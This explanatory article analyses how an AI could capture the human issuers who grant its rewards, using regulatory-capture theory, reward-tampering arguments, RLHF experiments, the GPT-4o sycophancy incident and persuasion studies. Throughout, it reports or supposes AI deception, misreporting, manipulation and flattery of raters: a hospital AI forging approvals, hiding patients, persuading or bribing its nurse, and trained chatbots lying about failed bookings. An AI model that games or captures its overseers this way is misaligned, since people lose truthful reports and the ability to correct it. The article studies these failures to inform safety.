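# How an AI could capture the people who grant its rewards

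## What it means to capture the people who grant an AI's rewards

Developers can try to keep an AI system steerable by making something it seeks depend on human approval. If only people may grant the reward, and they grant it for whatever they currently want done, the AI has a reason to keep serving them after their goals change, because it can then earn the reward by pursuing the new goals. Nobody has to rebuild the system. This arrangement fails if the people come to grant the reward because doing so suits the AI, which can happen even when every approval they give is genuine. Economists and political scientists call the equivalent failure in government regulatory capture.

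In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they depend on people for their existence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts that conjecture into an evolutionary model in which AI systems multiply or die out partly according to the help that humans give them after failures. In the model, dependence favours helpful AIs only if humans direct their help accurately to the AIs that have benefited them and the AIs continue to need it. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even among AIs that cannot recover without humans. Humans can lose that accuracy when an AI captures the people who grant its rewards.

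*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives an economic argument for the same hope. Even an AI strong enough to take whatever exists cannot steal goods that people have not yet produced, so a patient AI has reason to pay for them in advance. Approval is such a good because it does not exist until someone gives it, but the AI can still influence the person who gives it.

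### Ratings and payments

A human-supplied reward is anything an AI works for that only humans are supposed to grant. The most familiar example is the ratings used to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers or score them one at a time. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Over many rounds, the chatbot does more of whatever the raters favoured, including things the developer did not want them to favour. This can happen even if the chatbot has no desire to score well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise defines an incentive without requiring such a desire: an AI has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training.

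The other form is a deal. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny et al., 2025) proposes compensating AIs that are misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) but too weak to take over, in return for revealing their misalignment and cooperating. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a broader proposal that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. An AI that only wants a high score from a grader would suit this approach, because granting the score takes almost no resources.

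Developers take a sample of the tasks the AI will do and, for each one, choose a neutral outcome that the AI receives if they catch it misbehaving. They then look for a reward that is easy to provide, such that the AI is roughly indifferent between receiving it for certain and taking a gamble with, say, a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. Once the AI is at work, developers give it the reward whenever it appears to cooperate, and they may add a bonus for doing the task well. Redwood Research says the policy must not make the AI much less useful or encourage more ambitious misaligned goals, and that it will not restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

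Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AIs real money and training them to value each further dollar less than the last, so that they prefer a small safe income to a gamble on taking over the world. In its running example, the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of honouring their offer. It then cooperates for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day. The payers might be individuals who have made promises, a team inside an AI company, or the trustees of a charity with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. Money fits the idea of a human-supplied reward less neatly than a score does, since an AI could also steal it or earn it from an outsider. Forethought considers rewarding AIs with points that developers control, but prefers money because an AI trained to care about points may also care about other things.

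### Principal, issuer and AI

All these schemes involve three roles. The issuer is a real human with authority to grant or withhold rewards. The principal is the person, public or institution the issuer acts for. The AI seeks the rewards. Sometimes one person is both principal and issuer, as when a customer rates an answer to their own question, but a paid rater, an auditor or a trustee acts for somebody else.

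Capture is a lasting change in which an issuer starts granting rewards to serve the AI instead of the principal. A single favour does not count as capture. Capture requires no crime or secrecy, and the issuer may sincerely believe that nothing has changed. A captured issuer may also approve good work for months; the problem appears when the AI's interests differ from the principal's.

For example, a hospital might use an AI to manage its surgical waiting list. The patients are the principal, and a senior nurse is the issuer. Each month the nurse decides whether the AI has earned a score, which the AI seeks and only the nurse may grant. This month the average wait has fallen because the AI removed the patients whose operations are hardest to schedule. No patient would reward that, but the AI could still get the score in four ways.

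The AI can forge an approval in the nurse's name without her ever seeing it. It can take over the software that records scores and decides whose approvals count. It can send the nurse a report that contains only true figures but leaves out the missing patients, so that she approves it in good faith. Or the nurse can approve the report because she has come to look after the AI's score, even though she knows about the missing patients or has taken care not to find out, and she will do the same next month.

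Suppose the hospital now checks that a living, authorised person gave each approval, with a hardware key and a face scan. That stops the forgery. It does not stop the seizure, because the check runs inside the system that the AI controls and returns whatever result the AI sets; the remedy there is ordinary computer security, which keeps the system out of the AI's reach in the first place. The mistaken nurse passes the check, since she did approve. She is what one might call a gameable issuer, someone whom an AI can lead to reward behaviour that the principal would not reward, and better information would put her right: show her the missing names and she withdraws the score. The captured nurse passes too, with the same key and the same face, and the list of names changes nothing. (Proving which of the two nurses one is dealing with is a hard problem of its own.)

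A captured issuer can undo a reward scheme even when its monitoring works. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a scheme in which an AI receives a reward of 0.9 by default, between 0.9 and 1 if it also completes its task, and 0 if developers catch it pursuing an unacceptable outcome. Misbehaviour can gain the AI at most 0.1 over the default, so it can raise the AI's expected reward only if the chance of losing the reward is below 10%. Suppose monitors catch half of all attempts. If the issuer always cuts the reward when an attempt is caught, the AI loses it in 50% of attempts and does better by behaving. If a captured issuer cuts it for only one in ten of the attempts caught, the AI loses it in just 5% of attempts, and misbehaviour can raise its expected reward.

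The proposals to pay AIs are also vulnerable to capture, because somebody must decide what counts as catching the AI. They mostly compare cooperation with rebellion, but an AI could also capture the people who make that decision, leaving them in their posts while it continues to receive payments.

### Persuasion, bribery, dependence and threats

An AI can capture an issuer by persuasion, changing what the issuer believes or values until approvals that serve the AI seem right. It can use bribery, giving or promising the issuer anything of value, including services and future favours, in return for a reward. It can also rely on dependence, where the issuer would lose something the AI provides if they withheld the reward, or cannot judge without the AI's help.

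Threats differ from capture, although writers on the subject have tended to mention the two together. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) reports that Marcus Hutter discussed both in 2005, in connection with AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might increase the reward by manipulating or threatening those humans. A nurse who signs under threat still thinks the AI deserves nothing, and she will act on that judgement again once she feels safe. She needs protection and a secure way to report what happened, whereas a captured nurse may not want to report anything. Dependence is the hardest case to distinguish from a threat, because losing the AI's help can feel like a punishment, but a threat adds a harm that the issuer would not otherwise face.

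Hibbard also gives an extreme example that does count as capture. An AI is rewarded for helping a human, then operates on the human's brain so that it gets the reward whether it helps or not.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

The best-known explanation of why officials come to serve the businesses they supervise comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it, and he attacked the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public.

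Stigler explained capture by a difference in stakes. He put the cost of American quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year or more for buyers of petroleum products. That was about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, too little to make it worth anyone's while to study the quotas and campaign against them. The gains went to a far smaller number of oil companies, which had good reason to put a great deal of effort into the quotas. Stigler held that the industry in such cases gains less than everyone else loses in total. The policy survives because each company gains much more than any one member of the public loses, and so puts more into influencing the people who decide. A small group of producers also finds it easier to organise than a mass of consumers does, a point that ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, traces to Mancur Olson's work on collective action.

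Stigler lists several forms the investment can take, including campaign contributions, donated services and jobs for party workers. An industry can also give its legal business to a congressman's law firm, which involves no cash gift but is still a bribe if bribes include services. If a representative refuses to help, several large industries may back a more obliging successor. Sometimes the industry's influence is visible in the rule itself. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more.

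Stigler's evidence is weaker than his reputation suggests. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, he conceded that the results were not robust, and more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in the article, the first being that "as a rule" is an overclaim. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Much of what he described also involved no shift, since industries obtained favourable rules from legislators at the outset, whereas the nurse in the hospital began by serving her patients. The part of his article that applies to AI is the argument about stakes, which does not depend on "as a rule" being true.

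### How far the comparison holds for an AI

The imbalance of stakes looks much the same. The AI stands to gain or lose from every approval, while each patient loses little on average from one bad approval, and most never hear of it. Lo and Zhao find a related problem among the humans in their model. Evaluating AIs takes effort and resources, but everybody benefits from better-behaved AIs, so selection favours the humans who leave the evaluating to others.

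But how much an AI could gain from capturing the issuer depends on the reward scheme. An AI that already receives 99% of what it wants among things that are easy to provide has little to gain from a friendlier issuer, as long as it behaves. Once it has done something that should forfeit the reward, a favorable verdict from the issuer is worth nearly the whole reward. Generous rewards therefore weaken the motive for capture in AIs that have behaved well and strengthen it in those that have misbehaved.

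Copies of an AI may also find it easier to act together than firms in an industry do. Firms must stop one another from benefiting from lobbying without paying for it. Whether copies of an AI have the same problem depends on how much each running copy cares about resources that go to the others, which Forethought leaves open. If each copy cares about those resources as much as its own, every copy gains when one of them captures an issuer, and none has a reason to hold back.

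The comparison fits less well on cost. For Stigler, political influence is expensive enough to shut out the smallest industries unless they have some special advantage, and a lobbyist can meet privately with only one official at a time. An AI can talk privately to every issuer at once, and the hundredth conversation costs no more than the first. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents simultaneously on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. Appointing more issuers may therefore raise the cost of capture much less for an AI than for a firm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says that a system that can influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to change them. However, developers can log an AI's conversations, which no one does for a lobbyist's private meetings.

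A more basic doubt is whether the AI wants anything. Stigler could assume that firms want profit, but Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* treats it as an open question whether AI models have wants. It uses a behavioural test instead, under which an AI wants something if getting it would meaningfully change what the AI does. By that test, there is little evidence that AIs want payment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to put its objections to Fish directly.

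Redwood Research informally tried its own procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, which generally denied having the relevant kind of preferences. This is weak evidence because there were only two samples, and in one of them a summary of the model's reasoning suggested that it regarded such preferences as unwelcome, which would give it a motive to deny them.

An AI that wants nothing an issuer can grant has no reason to invest in issuers the way Stigler's industries invest in politicians, so it would not capture them deliberately. Capture could still happen, because training on human approval can reinforce behaviour that wins issuers over without the AI planning it.

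## How learning from human approval favours capture

An AI can come to influence the people who reward it in two ways. It can work out that its reward depends on them and plan to influence them. Or training can reinforce whatever earned approval before, including behaviour that influences the people who give it. The case for the planning route is mostly theoretical so far, while the training route is supported by a growing number of experiments and at least one incident in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

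### An AI that plans to influence the issuer

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an idealised agent that must learn its goal from observation. Its designers send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

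In the hospital example, the AI could attribute its reward either to the patients getting their operations or to the nurse entering a good score. Both happen in an ordinary month, so to tell which one matters, the AI can arrange a month in which the patients do badly but the nurse enters a good score. If the reward still arrives, it doesn't depend on how the patients do. No month can show that the reward doesn't depend on being granted, because a reward never arrives unless something has granted it. An AI that reasons this way will try to control how its reward is granted.

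The argument needs several assumptions. The agent must be good enough at forming hypotheses to think of both explanations, and must not start with a strong bias towards the one its designers meant. Testing the two against each other must seem to it to take little effort and be worthwhile. Some way of intervening must exist, and the agent must be able to carry it out against people who would stop it. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions in all and argues that a sufficiently advanced agent meeting them would cause everyone to die. Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to avoid the problem and their biggest concerns with each. One of these ways is risk aversion, which Forethought's proposal to pay AIs relies on.

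An AI could intervene by taking over the software that records scores instead of capturing the nurse. Securing that software can increase the pressure on her, because she is then the part of the process the AI can still affect.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to check where such a motive can arise. The paper draws the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else. The agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. It can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence a feature of the world only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that feature, to a reward. Even where such a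 chain exists, the agent may not have the goal.

The term feedback tampering covers cases where an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. In one hypothetical case, an agent has to learn from people whether they want rocks or diamonds, and discovers that rewriting its reward function and escaping correction would earn it more reward. An agent would achieve much the same result by persuading its supervisor to want rocks.

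The AI's decisions can affect the nurse's score in two ways. They can change patients' waiting times, which the hospital wants her to judge, or they can change her own standards and loyalties. To rule out capture, the hospital would have to prevent the second effect while preserving the first, which is difficult when she deals with the AI every day. Everitt and colleagues mention one family of remedies, decoupled feedback, in which people judge hypothetical behaviour. That could help with general rules about what deserves a reward, but somebody still has to judge the month's actual work.

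These arguments concern agents that pursue reward, and trained systems may not. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the model, but the finished model may have no concept of reward or interest in it. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people do not try to have as many as possible. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, discusses this objection. Part of the answer is that Cohen's argument assumes less than it seems to. If an agent uses the reward it observes to revise its idea of success, and then pursues success, it will behave as the argument predicts whatever its deeper motive. It is unclear whether current chatbots do this, and early attempts to pay them found little sign that they want payment.

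### Training that strengthens whatever earned approval

Capture does not depend on the answer, because training on approval strengthens whatever behaviour people approved, regardless of why they approved it.

Suppose half of a chatbot's replies flatter the user. People approve 50% of the plain replies and 55% of the flattering ones, and each new version of the chatbot matches the mix of replies that people approved from the previous one. The odds of a flattering reply rise by 10% each round. After ten rounds about 72% of replies flatter, and after 25 rounds about 92% do. Real training is more complicated, and developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. But a preference too slight for any single rater to notice can still determine how the model behaves.

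In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' own ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users, in situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. In each round, the users gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones. They then used the new version in the next round.

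They chose four settings in which a user might approve of something harmful:

- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them.
- **Booking:** the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate it badly if it mentioned the error.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead they had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
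- **Politics:** users asked questions that gave away their own opinions.

The original chatbot mostly behaved well, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

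### The 2% of users who could be gamed

Every user in those runs was gameable. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. The gameable users had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others had backgrounds that implied they made their own decisions. The two groups also rated replies differently.

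Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages. It also occurred when the backgrounds did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the chatbot could identify them from other cues.

Among 50 issuers, 2% is one person, so an overseer who looked at average behaviour, or asked most of the issuers how the AI treated them, would conclude that it treated people well. Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often missed the problem too, because training left the chatbot's scores unchanged even when every user was gameable. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, its scores did not differ from the original model's.

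The researchers tried to fix the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's test scores, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was under control.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several variations, including rating harm on a finer scale and training the chatbot against the removed conversations. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter detected this kind of harm less reliably. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter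 caught most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that got through.

When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified a harmful reply by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model is doing, but this result is roughly what one would expect if training had strengthened the behaviour and the chatbot had found reasons for it afterwards. Searching an AI's reasoning for a plan to win over the people who grant its rewards could therefore turn up nothing.

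The experiment's main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly training on real users would have been costly and ethically difficult, and that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give ratings of this sort. That seems plausible, but the experiment cannot show how large the fraction is. Paid raters should also be harder to target than users, because the AI usually knows nothing about who will rate it.

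The experiment also does not show capture, since the users were gameable from the start and nothing the chatbot did gave them lasting new standards. The benefits of capture come later, as when the AI works on the nurse in March and benefits in June. Training that credits each reply only with the immediate approval it gets does not reward the AI for that delayed benefit. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve.

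Capture can also build up more slowly. If a developer keeps retraining on ratings from the same people, and flattery gradually changes what they approve of, each round of ratings comes from people who are a little easier to please. This can happen even if no round of training is meant to change them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a real product six months after that experiment. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

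OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes, including updates to how the model used memory and newer data, had looked good separately but together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the ratings from the other changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

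The checks before release failed. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. Training had pushed the model towards what users approve of, so their approval was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

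OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking its release, even when user tests look good. In effect, this gave people other than users more say over whether a model deserved users' approval.

### Paid evaluators who were trying to be accurate

A paid evaluator who earns more for correct judgements should be harder to please with a wrong answer than a chatbot user, who may want to be flattered. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 native English speakers to check answers to questions about long passages, and ten students with programming experience to check short programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.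 Both groups earned more when they judged correctly, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained small models on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they trained two reward models, one on judgements of arguments about the same kind of question and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available, because the students tended to write only a few simple tests themselves.

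Training made the evaluators approve more answers without making the answers much more accurate:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
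| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In one case the evaluators did worse than chance, though they had not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. That model had learned to invent convincing quotations and statistics, to argue consistently for wrong answers, and to write tangled programs that passed the students' tests but failed more thorough ones.

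*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts serious doubt on whether ordinary training causes this. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that, during training, the model saw passages cut so short that an estimated 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the passages. Under these conditions the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the model and the reward model the whole passage and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the apparent gaming disappeared. They fixed one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design.

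The cut passages were only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues shortened them again but kept their other changes, the newer model learned little, but accuracy did not drop as it had in the original experiment. The result seems to depend on details of the set-up. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much of that incentive shows up when a developer trains a model on paid raters' judgements in the usual way.

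The original study's remaining finding is that real people, paid to be accurate, accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from another that was about equally accurate. These evaluators were gameable issuers but had not been captured, and more time or a better way to check answers might have helped them.

### Approval that gives no reason

The evaluators in that study made mistakes, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that an AI's own answers can distort its training even when the people comparing them make no mistakes. The training data record which answer someone preferred but not why. The AI being trained also writes the answers, so it affects what people choose between.

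The researchers trained a small model to respond to requests containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, in roughly equal numbers. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each request with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, only the best answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the worst did. Human raters in a separate survey gave a similar result, 36% against 1.3%.

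When GPT-4.1 compared two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But after the model was trained on GPT-4.1's rankings, the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

Harmful content can spread this way too. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and attempts by the AI to preserve itself or acquire resources. This time a reward model picked the best of up to 16 answers, and all nine biases became more common. When answers that mentioned "AI" were only slightly better than the rest, picking the best of 16 still raised their share from 11% to 33%. Their share did not rise when they were no better.

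An honest issuer of rewards can therefore strengthen behaviour she would never knowingly reward. If the hospital AI's best reports also tend to ask for wider access to patients' records, the nurse may approve them for their quality, and training will strengthen the requests too. Replacing the nurse may not help. When Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that also did not favour the word "AI", the word still became more common, because the better answers still contained it.

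Methods designed to make reward models harder to game did not solve the problem. Two of the three tested slowed the spread of the word but lost much of the improvement in quality. The paper's own method for detecting the problem gave a false alarm 56% of the time.

They built the link between quality and bias deliberately, and say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces one. But a small share of biased choices may be enough, since in a further test they had an effect comparable to that of the fully distorted data when they made up only 5% of the comparisons.

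### How much sycophancy comes from human feedback

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training from human preferences. If they are right, sycophancy is early evidence that learning from approval corrupts AIs. Work from late 2026 only partly supports this.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families, at different stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people or other models prefer. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions and measured how suggesting a wrong answer changed their responses.

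Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Human approval cannot explain this, because nobody had yet rated the models' answers. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave them up more often, even when it had been confident.

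But this weakness appeared as soon as the models had learned to imitate example answers, before they learned from preferences. Training on preferences then reduced it in the Tülu-3 family, while in the OLMo-2 family it grew at every stage. Human approval may still have played an indirect part, since the example answers could have come from people or chatbots that themselves tended to please. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which the weakness grew mainly during training on preferences. Their own main tests used small models that answered with a single letter, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems or those that reason before answering.

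In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), who all did the work at Meta, examined whether people favour answers that agree with them in three collections of human comparisons. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, a collection from the AI company Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. This gap of 10.6 points was the largest of the three. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

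The agreement people preferred was often warranted. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena still showed a 23.4-point gap in favour of the more agreeable answer. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from who is choosing and what they think their task is.

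A small average preference for flattery can still be a problem. Repeated training can build on it, and an AI that can tell its raters apart can learn from the few who reward flattery, as the experiment with 2% of users showed. But the small average is evidence against the idea that people generally teach AIs to flatter them.

Replacing human raters with AI ones does not remove the pressure to agree either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge told to stress values they thought likely to reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on scores from a judge told to play those values down. Adding a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models with no further training.

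## How persuasion captures an issuer

Persuasion can change what an issuer believes about a piece of work, about the AI, or about what she owes it. In the hospital example, the AI might convince the nurse that this month's waiting list is in good order. It might convince her that it is careful and honest, so that its reports need little checking. Or it might convince her that it deserves a good score, perhaps because it has worked hard or because losing the score would hurt it.

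The AI has to argue for each month's waiting list separately, but the nurse's belief about its character carries over from month to month. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is hiding patients. She then notices a gap in the records that is four times as likely if the AI is hiding patients as if it isn't. She should now put the chance at 50%, and she will probably investigate. If earlier conversations have lowered her starting estimate to 2%, the same gap raises it only to about 8%, and she may let it pass. She reasons correctly in both cases and means the patients no harm. But the more she trusts the AI, the less she checks, and the less likely she is to find evidence that her trust is misplaced.

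A belief about what she owes the AI can be even harder to change, because finding a missing name doesn't disprove it. She can know that the AI dropped patients from the list and still feel that taking away its score would be unfair. That feeling then influences every later decision, and she will defend each one in good faith.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human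 or an AI. All the human persuaders except the randomly recruited ones competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Rise in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead, and a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
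| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

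An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had reached a similar result. It assigned the AIs' instructions at random, then compared the number of claims each instruction produced with people's opinions afterwards. The 2026 study had its AIs use the approach that had worked best, which was to supply information.

The information did not have to be true. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). If the nurse is no better at spotting falsehoods than these participants were, her impression that the AI is honest is weak evidence that it is.

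### Donations, and what remained months later

An issuer has to act to grant a reward, and people who change their opinion do not always change what they do. In the fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. One group first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and another to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

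Capture requires lasting influence, though, and most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants. Some answered the policy questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

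An issuer may talk to the AI every month. Whether the persuasion builds up depends on how its effect fades between conversations. If the effect faded by the same proportion each month, about 83% would remain from one month to the next, and the AI could build on it. If nearly all of it faded within weeks, each conversation would start almost from nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research.

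Their participants also differed from issuers in ways that could help or hurt an AI. They were volunteers talking to strangers, with no duty to anyone else and only a pound at stake. A trained issuer should know her subject better, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), though that lead doesn't measure how far either group moved. The AIs argued for policies and a charity from which they gained nothing, whereas a nurse who remembers that the AI is arguing for its own score may discount what it tells her. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could persuade the people who audit it, but their experiments do not test that.

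### Cultural capture

Bank regulators are a closer comparison for an issuer in long contact with an AI, because they may spend years alongside the firms they supervise. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American agencies so often adopted the banks' positions in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis.

One of Kwak's examples began in 1992, when a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business because the rules there suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The regulator's position was defensible, since freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules might make credit cheaper. But Kwak asks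 why the banks' arguments kept winning when both sides had plausible ones.

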